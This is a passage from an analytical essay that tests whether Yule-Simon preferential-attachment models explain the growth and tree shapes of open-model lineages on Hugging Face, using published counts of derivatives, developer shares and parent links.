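The calculation so far leaves out most of the models on Hugging Face. With α at 0.094, Simon's model implies about 35,000 roots that nobody has built on, but the platform had 1.87 million models outside Wei and colleagues' network.

Suppose that all of these are roots. Together with the roots in the network, they make 1.90 million lineages among 2.56 million models, so α is 0.74 and the predicted exponent is 4.9. Simon's model then predicts that 80 per cent of lineages have a single member, but 98 per cent do. It predicts that lineages with at least one derivative average 2.7 members, but they average 21. It also predicts that the largest lineage has around a hundred members. IBM's Granite tree, with 147, is already larger than that, and a parent with 4,800 fine-tunes would be practically impossible under the model.

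In Yule's version, ρ can be chosen freely, but it would have to be about 58 for 98 per cent of lineages to have only one member. A population of this size would then probably contain no lineage with more than five members. On this definition of a root, the Yule-Simon distribution can fit either the many single-member lineages or the few very large ones, but not both.

Many of the unconnected models must be derivatives with no recorded parent, however. Laufer and colleagues found that models with family ties almost always have a model card, while missing cards are far more common among models without them. A missing parent is therefore often part of a general lack of documentation. Nobody knows how many of the 1.87 million are undocumented derivatives, and the result depends almost entirely on that number:

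| Unconnected models that are really derivatives | α | Predicted exponent | Single-member lineages, predicted | Single-member lineages, implied by the data |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0.74 | 4.9 | 80% | 98% |
| Half | 0.38 | 2.6 | 62% | 97% |
| 90 per cent | 0.09 | 2.1 | 52% | 85% |
| 98 per cent | 0.03 | 2.0 | 51% | 54% |

These calculations assume that every undocumented derivative belongs to a lineage that already has documented ones. If some belong to roots that appear to stand alone, the figures in the last column are too high. Even so, the law fits the single-member lineages only if almost everything outside the network is an undocumented derivative. That seems unlikely, but a researcher could check it by comparing the weights of a random sample of unconnected models with those of well-known roots.

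The predicted concentration also depends on what counts as a root. The calculations above treat each size of a model as a separate root, but someone interested in who is responsible for a lineage might reasonably group all the sizes in a release. If each root release had five sizes on average, grouping them would cut α from 0.094 to about 0.02. The predicted exponent would fall only from 2.10 to 2.02, but the top 1 per cent of lineages would have about nine tenths of all models instead of two thirds.

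Grouping derivatives by developer produces even larger groups. Rai reports that Alibaba has released more than 460 Qwen models. These have 151,448 derivatives, an average of about 330 each, which all count as one group when the unit is the developer. That group grew as Alibaba kept releasing new models, but Simon's model doesn't account for a founder that keeps adding roots to its group. The size law may describe developers' totals well, but if it does, the reason is probably not the one Simon gave.

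### Why a straight line is weak evidence

A power law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes. Other distributions can look almost as straight over the range the data cover, but researchers often take a roughly straight line as a sign of preferential attachment.

The most important alternative is the log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the size follows a bell curve. It arises when growth multiplies a group's size by many independent random factors. If μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm, the slope of the curve on a log-log graph is

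−1 − (ln x − μ)/σ²

The slope gets steeper as *x* grows, so the line bends downwards, but very slowly when σ is large. If σ is 4, the slope changes by only 0.29 when *x* increases a hundredfold. With few very popular models at the end of the graph, such a bend would be hard to see by eye.

The number of fine-tunes per model could plausibly follow a log-normal distribution. In the growth curve that Bhandari and colleagues fitted, a model's number of fine-tunes levels off at e^λ − 1, where λ is its fitness. If λ followed a bell curve across models, these totals would be close to log-normal. Lasting differences between models would then explain why some have far more fine-tunes than others, without Yule's assumption that every model has the same chance.

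Wei and colleagues report that the largest gap between the fitted cumulative distribution and the observed one is 0.0198, or about 2 percentage points. That is small, but whether it is small enough to be consistent with a power law depends on how many models had five or more direct derivatives. If more than about 4,700 did, a true power law would produce a gap this large less than 5 per cent of the time. Even a good fit would not rule out another distribution that fits equally well.

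A direct comparison would require fitting a power law and a log-normal to the same data. One then subtracts the log probability of each observed count under the log-normal from its log probability under the power law, and adds up the differences. A positive total favours the power law and a negative total favours the log-normal. If the total is small compared with the random variation in the individual differences, the data are insufficient to distinguish the two. Wei and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

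Even if a power law clearly fit better than a log-normal, that would not establish the mechanism, as Yule's own mixture of fast-growing and slow-growing genera showed. But a better fit for the log-normal would be evidence against the Yule process with constant rates, at least as an account of the largest lineages. It would also matter for a registry, because the log-normal tail eventually falls faster than any power law. A regulator who extrapolated from today's data with a power law would therefore expect too many enormous lineages in future.

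Wei and colleagues, Bhandari and colleagues, and Laufer and colleagues did not fit the Yule-Simon distribution to lineage sizes. Wei and colleagues did plot the sizes of the connected parts of their network, but these are not lineage sizes, because merges join many lineages into one giant component.

Laufer and colleagues have made their dataset public, so others could run the test by tracing each model back to its root, setting aside merges between lineages, and counting the members of each lineage. They would do best to start with lineages that have at least one derivative, to avoid having to decide which unconnected models are roots. Among these lineages, Simon's model with α = 0.094 predicts that 36 per cent have exactly two members and 17 per cent have exactly three. A power-law fit that starts at five derivatives does not test this part of the distribution. Undocumented derivatives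 would still make some lineages look smaller than they are, so a moderate excess of two-member lineages would not be enough to reject Simon's model.

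## Whether lineages grow independently and at one constant rate

If every model attracts derivatives at the same rate, a lineage with 1 per cent of the existing models should receive about 1 per cent of the next derivatives. Growth figures can test this without a fitted distribution of sizes. The figures for the leading open language models are very far from this prediction.

### The Pólya urn test

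In a Pólya urn, each draw adds a ball of the colour drawn. Suppose the urn holds 10,000 balls, of which 100 are red. The next ball added is red with probability 1 per cent, so the red share becomes 101/10,001 one time in a hundred and 100/10,001 otherwise. The average of these outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, is exactly 1 per cent. The same calculation works at every later draw, so the expected share stays at 1 per cent.

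The actual share varies slightly, mostly in the early draws, when each new ball changes it most. In the long run it settles at a value from a beta distribution with a standard deviation of √(0.01 × 0.99 / 10,001), or about 0.1 percentage points. Under equal rates, a lineage with 100 of 10,000 models should therefore stay near 1 per cent, give or take about 0.1 points.

New roots slightly lower a lineage's expected share, because they start lineages of their own. With α at 0.094, the estimate from the network that Wei and colleagues built, doubling the number of models would lower the expected share from 1 per cent to 0.94 per cent.

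### Qwen's rise and Meta's fall

In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) followed about 1,500 leading open language models and calculated each developer's monthly share of new derivatives. Qwen's share rose from 1 per cent in January 2024 to 69 per cent in February 2026. Meta's rose from 25 per cent in November 2023 to a peak of 44 per cent in August 2024, then fell to 11 per cent. The French company Mistral had peaked earlier, at 57 per cent in December 2023. By February 2026, all European models together had 4 per cent.

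New roots can't account for a fall as large as Meta's. With α at 0.094, the number of models would have to grow about 2.5 million-fold to cut an old lineage's share to a quarter of what it was. If the number of models had tripled after August 2024, new roots alone would have lowered Meta's share from 44 per cent to about 40.

The counting rules could exaggerate the fall. Lambert and Brand count only derivatives made directly from a model on their list, so they miss a fine-tune of someone else's Llama fine-tune. Their count would therefore understate the growth of an old lineage that now grows mainly through later generations. But only about a fifth of the fine-tunes in Laufer and colleagues' data were made from another fine-tune, so this is unlikely to explain a fourfold drop.

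A more serious objection is that Qwen is a brand, not a lineage. Alibaba released Qwen2.5 in September 2024, which Lambert and Brand consider the turning point, followed by Qwen3 in April 2025 and Qwen3.5 in February 2026. Qwen3 alone has 66 models, and Qwen's Hugging Face page now also has a Qwen4 collection. Perhaps the rise from 1 per cent to 69 is the sum of many lineages that each began later, rather than the growth of a single one.

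The objection is right about the unit, but accepting it makes equal rates harder to defend. A late root begins with one member and has little time to catch up. At equal rates, if the population has grown tenfold since a root appeared, its lineage should have about eight members. Alibaba's 460 or so Qwen models would then have fewer than 4,000 members in their lineages, even if all 460 were roots. Many are not, including Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The platform counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives in August 2026.

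Alibaba's roots attracted derivatives far faster than they would have if all lineages grew at the same rate. The monthly shares do not show whether each Qwen lineage then kept growing at a steady rate per member. Checking that would require separate counts for each root. There is also some evidence of stability, since Llama kept about 10 per cent of new derivatives from May 2025 to March 2026 although Meta released few models. An urn model would produce much the same result.

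### Whether the rate stays constant as models age

The Yule process also assumes that a model's appeal to developers does not fade with time. For *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models*, Choksi, Mandel and Benthall (2025) collected the comments and pull requests (proposed changes to a repository's files) on 1.12 million Hugging Face models up to December 2024. Activity on a model lasted 43 days on average. Among models with at least 100 days of activity, comments fell steeply over the first 50 days and then stayed low. The decline was steepest for the models with the largest communities.

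Comments are an imperfect guide to derivatives. Only 8.5 per cent of the models had any comments or pull requests. Many commenters were having trouble getting a new model to run, and these discussions may end because somebody solved the problem. Developers could go on fine-tuning the model long after that.

Some models also age much more slowly than others. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (2026) ranks models from before 2022 by how much of their peak scientific use they still had in 2025, and the top ten are all pretrained base models. Six weeks may therefore be a fair average for all models but far too short for the roots from which most fine-tunes come.

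The creation dates of derivatives provide more direct evidence. Laufer and colleagues plotted the growth of the ten largest families in their data and found S-shaped curves, with a slow start, rapid growth and then a levelling-off. A lineage with a constant rate per member would keep growing exponentially. Hugging Face as a whole was still growing quickly, so a family that had stopped growing was losing share. Ten families are a small sample, and merges may have joined several lineages into one family, but merging seems unlikely to slow growth.

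Ageing in individual models is not enough to produce such a curve. If each model's rate starts at *s* and declines exponentially at rate *d*, and *s* is larger than *d*, the lineage still grows exponentially in the long run, at rate *s* − *d*, because every new derivative starts at the full rate. If a lineage levels off, its newer members are attracting too few derivatives to make up for the declining interest in the older ones.

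### Whether lineages grow independently

In Yule's process, lineages grow independently of each other. Simon's version allows mild competition, because each new derivative goes to only one lineage. But a new root is only one model among many, so its release should barely affect the older lineages.

Users seem to move from old releases to new ones. Choksi and colleagues looked at models tagged for MLX, Apple's software for machine learning on its own chips, and found that discussion surged around each new release and then died down. They call such communities "nomadic" and found similar patterns among models for finance, role-playing and image generation. Across the platform, the last three months of their data had almost nine times as many comments as the first three, but the number of comments per model hardly changed.

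Hugging Face's spring report also says that organisations whose development stagnates tend to lose share quickly to those that update often. *What do we know about Hugging Face?* (2024) had already found much higher turnover on the platform than in traditional software package registries.

The models that take work away from an old root are probably new roots and not its own derivatives. Wei and colleagues examined 29,286 models that have both a parent and derivatives of their own. For each one, they counted the models that other people built in the 90 days after its release. *X* is the number built on the new model alone, *Z* the number built on its parent alone, and *Y* the number built on both. Their index is

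(X − Z) / (X + Y + Z)

It runs from −1, when everyone stays with the parent, to 1, when everyone moves to the new model. The average was −0.53, with a large peak near −1. The sample leaves out derivatives that nobody built on, so the average for all derivatives would probably be lower.

Derivatives of the same model may also compete. Liu, Kang and Yang (2026), in *Racing to Release*, studied 66,935 derivatives of 805 base models from 2024, using likes as a measure of recognition. When twice as many derivatives of a base model came out in the same week, each received about 4.5 per cent fewer likes, after allowing for downloads. The effect was negative in ten of the twelve monthly groups and statistically significant in seven.

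They also found that derivatives received fewer likes the later they appeared after the base model. This result is less convincing, because later derivatives had less time to collect likes before the data were gathered in February 2026, and some were only a few weeks old by then. Neither result directly measures how lineages grow, because both are based on likes rather than the number of derivatives.

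Automated uploads also break independence, because they add many models to one lineage at once. Lambert and Brand attribute an outlier in their June 2024 figures mostly to spam that met their requirement of more than five downloads. Liu and colleagues removed derivatives with fewer than five likes and fewer than five downloads because they were probably automated or spam.

Such bursts make shares less stable, but not nearly enough to make equal rates plausible. Suppose all uploads came in batches of 100, each going to a single lineage. A population of 10,000 models would then behave like an urn with 100 balls. A lineage with a 1 per cent share would have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point instead of 0.1. Its chance of ending up above 69 per cent would still be about one in 10^50.

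### Growth with lasting differences in fitness

The simplest repair to the model is to let some lineages grow faster than others. The physicists Ginestra Bianconi and Albert-László Barabási proposed a model of this kind for networks in 2001. Applied to lineages, it gives each one a fixed fitness η, and a lineage with *n* members gains the next derivative with probability proportional to η*n*. This is ordinary preferential attachment if every lineage has the same fitness, but if fitness varies, a fitter lineage can overtake a much older one.

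A fixed advantage could produce a rise like Qwen's. Qwen's share rose from 1 per cent to 69 per cent in 25 months, so the odds, the ratio of Qwen derivatives to all others, rose about 220-fold. A constant difference in growth rates that doubled the odds every 3.2 months would produce this increase. Meta's share could also have risen and fallen without any change in its fitness. A lineage gains share while it is fitter than the average of its competitors, weighted by size, and loses share once fitter lineages have grown enough to raise that average above its own fitness.

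This flexibility is also a weakness. If the only evidence of a lineage's fitness is that it grew quickly, then fitness doesn't explain the growth. Someone would have to measure fitness in advance, or at least connect it to something else about the model.

*Learning From the Best* (2026) comes closest to doing so. It extracted 31 features from 66,909 Hugging Face models and trained a classifier to tell popular models from unpopular ones. When popularity was measured by downloads, the classifier, given one of each, ranked the popular model higher 86 per cent of the time. The length of the documentation and the number of code examples were among the most useful features. But a developer may well write better documentation after a model becomes popular, so the result does not show that popular models could have been identified on release day. The classifier was also not trained to predict derivatives.

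### The citation model and its failures

Fixed fitness does not explain why large families level off. Bhandari and colleagues therefore used a model that also includes ageing, which Wang, Song and Barabási had developed for citations of scientific papers. It assumes that a base model with *c* fine-tunes gains new ones at the rate

λ × (c + m) × p(t)

Here λ is the model's fitness. The term *c* + *m* represents preferential attachment, with the constant *m* giving a model with no fine-tunes a chance to get its first. The function p(t) describes how interest rises and then fades with time *t* since release, and has the shape of a log-normal distribution. Dividing the rate by *c* + *m* and adding up over time gives ln((c + m)/m) = λΦ((ln t − μ)/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Solving for *c* gives the formula that Bhandari and colleagues fitted:

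c(t) = m × (e^(λΦ((ln t − μ)/σ)) − 1)

They set *m* to 1 and measured *t* in months. Apart from fitness, each base model has two parameters. Immediacy, μ, determines how soon interest arrives. The ageing curve reaches its halfway point after e^μ months. Longevity, σ, determines how widely interest is spread over time.

For a model with λ = 5, σ = 1 and an ageing curve that is half over after three months, the formula gives 11 fine-tunes after three months, 97 after a year, 134 after two years and eventually 147. Most of the growth comes after the halfway point of the ageing curve, because by then there are more fine-tunes to attract others.

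Bhandari and colleagues report that the curve fits most models reasonably well, but a minority have sudden jumps that it cannot fit. They mark ten of the 50 base models with the most fine-tunes as failed fits, including Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. All ten have the same listed parameters, which would imply that each model gets less than one fine-tune in its lifetime.

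Some of the fits not marked as failures are also implausible. For Qwen1.5-0.5B, the listed values are λ = 21.2, μ close to zero and σ = 3.9. With these values, the formula gives about 40,000 fine-tunes after one month and 1.7 billion eventually. No parent in Laufer and colleagues' later data could have had more than about 10,500. Either the listed parameters or the formula as stated must be wrong for such models.

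The same paper also forecast far too many downloads for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. From 20 days of download data, Bhandari and colleagues predicted a total of 1.3 billion within 75 days. Lambert and Brand put the total at 24.8 million in May 2026, about a fiftieth of the forecast, well over a year after the model's release. Fine-tunes may be easier to predict than downloads, but a curve with three adjustable parameters per model can fit past growth well and still forecast poorly.

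It remains plausible that fitness, preferential attachment and ageing all play a part. Together they account for both late winners and S-shaped growth. These fits do not establish how much each contributes, or whether preferential attachment is needed at all.

### Founders among vision-language models

Researchers can look for an early-arrival advantage in the smaller population of vision-language models, which take images as well as text. Cebrian (2026), in *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families*, traced their parent links in a July 2025 snapshot of Hugging Face. Only 50 of the 22,928 fine-tunes of text-generation models, or 0.2 per cent, were vision-language models.

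Donut, a document-reading model from the South Korean company Naver, was the parent in 28.2 per cent of links from one vision-language model to another. The top three parents together accounted for 48.9 per cent. These percentages may not be exact, because they imply about 1,480 links in total, while the paper elsewhere counts 1,005. A few parents dominated at first, and fine-tuning later spread to more parents.

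This looks like the first-mover advantage in Simon's model, but the prediction depends heavily on what counts as a root. About 60 per cent of vision-language models have no recorded parent. If all of these are roots, α is 0.6 and the first lineage should have only about 2 per cent of the links. If most are undocumented derivatives and α is 0.1, the first lineage should have more than half. The observed 28 per cent is between the two, so it is not evidence for or against equal rates.

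Google released Gemma 3 in March 2025, only four months before the snapshot. By the time of the snapshot, three Gemma 3 models and Unsloth's copy of one of them had 13 per cent of all the links. If all lineages grew at the same rate, roots that arrived so late should have had almost none.

### How unequal rates can imitate preferential attachment

Preferential attachment may be unnecessary even where the Yule distribution fits perfectly. In *The Yule distribution and frailty*, de Blasio and Aalen (2007) considered networks in which each member gains links at its own fixed rate, however many it already has. They showed that a suitable spread of rates still produces the distribution.

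A simple case makes it clear how this can happen. Suppose that all lineages are the same age and that each gains derivatives at its own fixed rate. Let *z* be the number a lineage should have gained by now on average, and let *z* vary across lineages according to an exponential distribution with mean *b*. For a given *z*, the actual number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for independent events at a fixed rate. Averaging over all lineages, the probability of having gained exactly *k* derivatives is

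P(k) = ∫₀^∞ (e^(−z) z^k / k!) × (1/b) e^(−z/b) dz = (1/(1+b)) × (b/(1+b))^k

This is a geometric distribution. If *b* equals e^(sa) − 1, it is exactly the distribution that Yule derived for genera of age *a*. Yule assumed that all lineages start with the same prospects and that chance gains compound, but the same distribution of sizes arises here, where lineages differ from the start and nothing compounds.

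Yule knew of this problem in another setting. He and the epidemiologist Major Greenwood had shown that a distribution that seems to come from contagion, where each event makes the next more likely, can also come from a population whose members have different fixed risks. Statisticians call this "spurious contagion", and de Blasio and Aalen follow that usage in calling their own result spurious preferential attachment.

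To reproduce the full Yule distribution, including its power-law tail, the rates must follow a distribution with an equally heavy tail. This explanation therefore leaves open why some models are thousands of times more attractive than others. Differences in quality, size, licence and the developer's fame might multiply together to produce such a range, but nobody has measured whether they do.

Researchers often test for preferential attachment by grouping members by how many links they have and plotting how many more they gain in a short period. A straight line does not by itself show that growth is proportional to size. De Blasio and Aalen simulated both kinds of network and found nearly the same line in each. In the simple case above, the line is exactly straight, because a lineage that has already gained many derivatives probably has a high rate.

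The same ambiguity affects a finding in *What do we know about Hugging Face?* that more popular models have more descendants. The paper cites this as evidence that popularity drives people's choice of model. Developers might instead have chosen those models for their quality, which would make them popular and give them many descendants.

### Data that would separate the mechanisms

The distribution of lineage sizes at one point in time can rule out a mechanism that predicts a different distribution. But the exponent of 1.92 for direct derivatives is compatible with chance advantages that compound, with lasting differences between models, or with both.

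To tell these apart, a researcher would have to follow the same lineages through several separate periods. Each mechanism makes different predictions:

| How lineages grow | Monthly additions to one lineage | Two lineages of equal size but different ages |
|---|---|---|
| Equal constant rates, as in the Yule process | Rise in proportion to its size | Grow equally fast |
| Unequal fixed rates without preferential attachment | Stay level | The younger grows faster |
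| Fitness with preferential attachment | Rise, at a different pace in each lineage | The younger usually grows faster |
| Fitness, preferential attachment and ageing | Rise, then fall | The younger usually grows faster |

The last column provides a test of the Yule process. Suppose two lineages have 50 members each, but one is a year old and the other is two. If both grow at the same constant rate per member, their expected growth depends only on their size, so both should gain the same number of derivatives next month. If each has its own fixed rate, the younger should gain about twice as many, since it reached the same size in half the time. Comparing lineages in the same month also keeps the platform's growth from affecting the result.

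The monthly additions then help distinguish the remaining mechanisms. Real counts are noisy, so de Blasio and Aalen recommend comparing growth rates in consecutive periods statistically rather than by eye.

Much of the data already exists. A researcher could use the creation dates and parent links in the dataset that Laufer and colleagues published to reconstruct each lineage's monthly growth since March 2022. The dataset omits models that uploaders deleted before the snapshot, so old lineages might seem to have grown more slowly than they did. Repeated snapshots avoid this problem. Interconnects' *Open Models Dashboard* publishes daily figures for downloads and derivatives of the models it tracks, although Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*, calls all existing measures of open-model adoption "incredibly imprecise".

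Even good growth data might not show whether a lineage's additions keep rising because its popularity attracts developers or because developers discover its quality only gradually. The June 2024 spam could help distinguish these explanations, because it raised some models' derivative counts without improving the models. If popularity itself attracts developers, those models should afterwards have gained more genuine derivatives than similar models that were not spammed. If they did not, large lineages probably grew large because of something about the models themselves, which a regulator might be able to detect early enough to use as a trigger for registration.

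## Which models inside a lineage are fine-tuned again

The Yule process also assumes equal rates inside each lineage, so a student's fine-tune should attract new derivatives at the same rate as the famous base model it came from. Testing this assumption requires family trees, not just lineage sizes, because equal rates produce trees of a particular shape. If derivatives often have many derivatives of their own, a registry that lists only the root of each lineage would miss models that many people build on.

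### The random recursive tree

A random recursive tree grows from a single model by adding others one at a time, with each new model's parent chosen at random from all the models that already exist. Krapivsky and Redner (2023), in *The Magic of Networks Grown by Redirection*, treat it as the basic null model with which to compare other growing networks. A lineage in the Yule process is a tree of this kind, since each member is equally likely to be the parent of the next derivative.

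In such a tree, the root has surprisingly few children. The second model must be a child of the root because there is no other possible parent. The third has a one-in-two chance of being one, the fourth a one-in-three chance, and so on. In a lineage of 1,000 models, the root's expected number of children is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/999 ≈ 7.5

with a standard deviation of about 2.4. The tenth model to join can expect 4.7, so the root has only a modest advantage.

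*A random walk among random graphs* (2024) shows that about half the members of a large random recursive tree have no children, a quarter have one and an eighth have two. The largest number of children grows only as the base-2 logarithm of the tree's size, which is about ten for 1,000 models, so some later model usually has more children than the root. Addario-Berry and Eslava (2015) refine this growth result in *High degrees in random recursive trees*. Coll Josifov, Devroye and Lugosi (2026) note in *A study of centrality measures in random recursive trees* that the chance of the root having the most children falls towards zero as the tree grows.

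The trees are also fairly deep. The thousandth model is on average 7.5 generations below the root.

### How many children one model should have

For a whole population of lineages, the bookkeeping that Simon used for lineage sizes also works for children. Let M₀ be the number of models without children when there are *N* models in total. Each arrival adds one childless model. With probability (1−α)M₀/N, the newcomer is also the first derivative of a model that had none, which removes one. In the long run, therefore,

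M₀/N = 1 − (1−α)M₀/N

and the childless share is 1/(2−α). For a higher number of children *k*, models enter the group when they gain their *k*-th child and leave it when they gain another, so

M_k = (1−α)(M_(k−1) − M_k)

Each further child therefore multiplies the number of models by (1−α)/(2−α), and the share with at least *k* children is

((1−α)/(2−α))^k

This is a geometric distribution. With α = 0.09, close to the estimate from the Hugging Face network, the factor is 0.476. About 48 per cent of models should have at least one child, 2.5 per cent at least five and 0.06 per cent at least ten. The probability of at least 100 children is about 6 × 10^−33.

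The image-recognition model YOLO11 has 100 children. It is the most reused of the 16,977 models that the security survey *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) flagged as vulnerable. Having 100 children isn't extreme, since the power law that Wei and colleagues fitted implies that about 6 per cent of models with at least five children have 100 or more.

Age alone can't explain why some models have so many fine-tunes. Under the Yule process, even the oldest model in a population the size of Wei and colleagues' network should have only about 13 children, but the most popular parent in Laufer and colleagues' data has at least 4,800 fine-tunes.

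The Granite tree is smaller, with 147 models, and its root has 18 children. The root of a random recursive tree of that size would have five or six on average, and the chance of it having at least 18 is about one in a million. Laufer and colleagues chose the Granite tree as an illustration, so it may not be typical, but that choice alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

### Most derivatives have no derivatives of their own

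Equal rates also predict far more parent models than there are. In Wei and colleagues' network, 29,286 of the 653,042 derivatives (4.5 per cent) have derivatives of their own, about a tenth of the predicted share.

Part of the reason is technical. Adapters cannot run without the model they were trained on, and most people who quantize a model want to run it, not develop it further. Laufer and colleagues left adapters and quantized models out of their fine-tuning trees because they are far less likely to have descendants. But even if all 29,286 were fine-tunes or merges, only 11 per cent of fine-tunes and merges would have derivatives. The predicted share would then exceed 48 per cent, because the same number of derivatives would have fewer possible parents.

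Laufer and colleagues counted 40,922 chains from grandparent to parent to child, each ending in a different fine-tune. About 21 per cent of the fine-tunes in their data therefore have a parent that is also a fine-tune, and the other 79 per cent are direct children of the model at the top of the tree.

Under equal rates, roots would be the parents of about 9 per cent of new derivatives, because they make up about 9 per cent of all models. That figure depends on α, which is uncertain, but we can calculate a more generous limit without α from Wei and colleagues' counts of 61,386 base models and 653,042 derivatives. Even if all those base models were roots, there would be about 11 derivatives per root. In a lineage with 11 derivatives, the root should be the parent of about three, or 27 per cent. The percentage should be smaller in larger lineages, and differences in size between lineages can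 only lower the overall figure.

The 79 per cent figure is probably somewhat too high, because the fine-tuning trees don't count quantized models as derivatives. If someone fine-tunes Unsloth's quantized copy of a Llama model, the copy looks like the top of a tree. Such cases would have to be extremely common to bring the figure down to near 27 per cent.

### Shallow trees and a few very deep ones

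Laufer and colleagues also measured each family's structural virality, a statistic that Sharad Goel and colleagues developed to study how content spreads online. It is the number of links between two members of a tree, averaged over all pairs. If 999 derivatives all come directly from one root, almost every pair is two links apart and the structural virality is just under 2. Goel and colleagues associate low values with broadcasts, in which one source reaches everyone directly. A random recursive tree of 1,000 models has an expected structural virality of 11.

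Laufer and colleagues found that structural virality was quite low in many families, which is consistent with the large share of fine-tunes made directly from the model at the top of the family. They kept only the first parent listed for each merged model so that they could treat families with merges as trees.

Yet some models in the same data are nearly 40 generations deep, which is too deep if all models are fine-tuned at equal rates. The greatest depth in a random recursive tree of *n* models is close to e × ln *n* when *n* is large, or about 34 generations for 300,000 models. So although most of the Hugging Face trees are too shallow for the Yule process, a few are too deep.

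These long chains probably have a separate cause. Laufer and colleagues counted 10,965 fine-tunes at least three generations below the top of their tree, which is 27 per cent of the number at least two generations below it. If the number kept shrinking at that rate, the chains would end after about ten generations. The longest may come from a developer who repeatedly trains their own latest version and uploads each result. Comparing the account names along these chains would test this.

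### The Model Disruption Index

A static tree does not show whether developers ignored a new derivative or had little time to find it. Wei and colleagues' Model Disruption Index partly avoids this problem by comparing a derivative with its parent over the same 90 days. They adapted it from a measure for papers and patents, which counts a paper as disruptive if later authors cite it without citing the work it built on. The index is (X − Z)/(X + Y + Z), where *X* is the number of later models that build on the derivative alone, *Y* the number that build on both the derivative and its parent, and *Z* the number that build on the parent alone. If *X* is 3, *Y* is 1 and *Z* is 2, the index is (3 − 2)/6, or 0.17. A later model can build on both only if it has more than one parent, so for most models the index just compares *X* with *Z*.

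If every model attracted derivatives at the same rate, a model and its parent would on average gain equally many during the 90 days, and the average index should be about zero. In this sample it should be slightly positive, because Wei and colleagues included only derivatives that somebody eventually built on. The actual average was −0.53. For a single model, an index of −0.53 would mean that its parent attracted a little over three quarters of the new derivatives.

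The typical model has fewer derivatives relative to its parent than the average suggests. Wei and colleagues could read the size of 18,707 models from their names. Among those with under a billion parameters, the median index was −0.96, which means the parent had more than 50 derivatives for each one the new model had. Among those with over 10 billion parameters, the median was −0.80, or nine to one.

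A longer window does not seem to help. Wei and colleagues repeated the calculation with windows from 30 to 180 days, and more of the models had strongly negative values in the longer windows.

There were exceptions, mainly among fine-tunes. The index tended to become positive for models with more than about 149 direct derivatives. Wei and colleagues take this as a sign that a model needs wide adoption to draw developers away from its parent. However, the relation follows partly from how the index is defined, because a model's own derivatives count towards *X*.

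The average can be negative even if developers do not prefer a parent for being older or closer to the root. A popular model has many children, so it appears as the parent in more of these comparisons than an unpopular one. If models differed only in fitness, the parents would therefore be fitter than the average derivative, and the index would be negative. The result is evidence against equal rates, but it does not distinguish lasting differences in fitness from a special advantage of being the original.

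It also doesn't show which models people use. *Economies of Open Intelligence* describes a growing layer of intermediaries who quantize, fine-tune and repackage other developers' models. lmstudio-community, an account that publishes quantized copies, accounted for 16.4 per cent of downloads of models released in the year to August 2025, compared with 9.6 per cent for DeepSeek. Intermediaries can therefore matter a great deal to users even if their models have few derivatives.

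### Whether uploaders make the trees look flatter

All these results depend on the parents that uploaders name. *modelDNA* (2026), which presents a tool for verifying parentage, describes the record as "almost entirely on the honor system". Someone who fine-tunes an obscure fine-tune of Llama might name only Llama, either to help people searching for Llama derivatives find the new model or because they, like many people, take "base model" to mean the original model and not the immediate parent. The recorded tree would then be flatter than the real one, and the Model Disruption Index would be too low.

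Such errors would have to be extremely common for the equal-rates assumption to hold. If only 9 per cent of fine-tunes really came directly from a root, uploaders would have to wrongly name the root in about three quarters of the other cases to produce the recorded 79 per cent. That seems too many, because training software often fills in the parent's name automatically, and it normally records the model that the developer loaded, whether or not that model is famous.

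Misnaming also doesn't explain the popular derivatives. If uploaders left out intermediate models, those models would have fewer children on record than they really have. Equal rates would limit derivatives to about 18 children each in a network of this size, but some have well over 100. Uploaders might wrongly name a famous derivative such as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the parent, but in that case its fame is already making the rates unequal.

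Better labels would not show how much the errors matter. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, studied 317,133 language models and found that more than half of the entries for the method of reuse were empty. They trained a classifier to predict the missing entries from each model's tags and file of technical settings. This raised the number of chains with a known method at every step from 31,795 to 131,788, and fine-tuning alone became the most common pattern, at 57 per cent. But the classifier only predicts how a model was made from its recorded parent, and cannot find a parent that the uploader left out.

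Configuration files could provide a partial check on the parents named on model cards. Ajibode and colleagues reproduce the file of a model called rockchatbot, where one field contains the name of Microsoft's DialoGPT-small. Training software writes this field when it loads an existing model. Comparing the field with the parent on the model card for a large sample of fine-tunes would give a rough estimate of how often uploaders skip a generation. A more reliable answer requires comparing the weights.

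### Why the size law can survive

The trees don't have the shape that the Yule process produces, but the Yule-Simon distribution of lineage sizes does not depend on their shape. A mechanism called redirection, for example, starts by choosing an existing model at random, as before. The new model then attaches to the chosen model's parent with probability *r*, and to the chosen model otherwise. If the chosen model is the root, the new model attaches to the root.

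Something like this could easily happen on Hugging Face. A developer finds a fine-tune, sees its parent's name on the page and fine-tunes the parent instead. The first fine-tune has then helped its lineage grow without gaining a child itself.

Redirection never moves a newcomer to another lineage, because a model and its parent belong to the same one. Each lineage therefore still grows in proportion to its size, and the sizes follow the same distribution whatever the value of *r*. The trees, however, can look completely different. For a lineage of 1,000 models:

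| Where newcomers attach | Expected children of the root | Models without children |
|---|---:|---:|
| To the model they picked (*r* = 0) | 7.5 | 50% |
| To its parent half the time (*r* = 0.5) | 69 | 67% |
| Always to its parent (*r* = 1) | 999 | 99.9% |

In the last case, every new model attaches to the root. The second model has only the root to attach to, and each later one attaches to the root even though the root's children are also available. *Emergent Network Modularity* (2017) notes that this produces a star, with one model at the centre and all the others attached to it.

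The Hugging Face trees are close to this extreme. With α at 0.094 and *r* at about 0.95, redirection leaves 95.5 per cent of derivatives childless, as in Wei and colleagues' network. With the same values, it predicts that two thirds of derivatives come directly from a root. The share in Laufer and colleagues' fine-tuning trees is 79 per cent, which is much closer to this prediction than to the 9 per cent predicted under equal rates, although the two datasets count different kinds of derivative.

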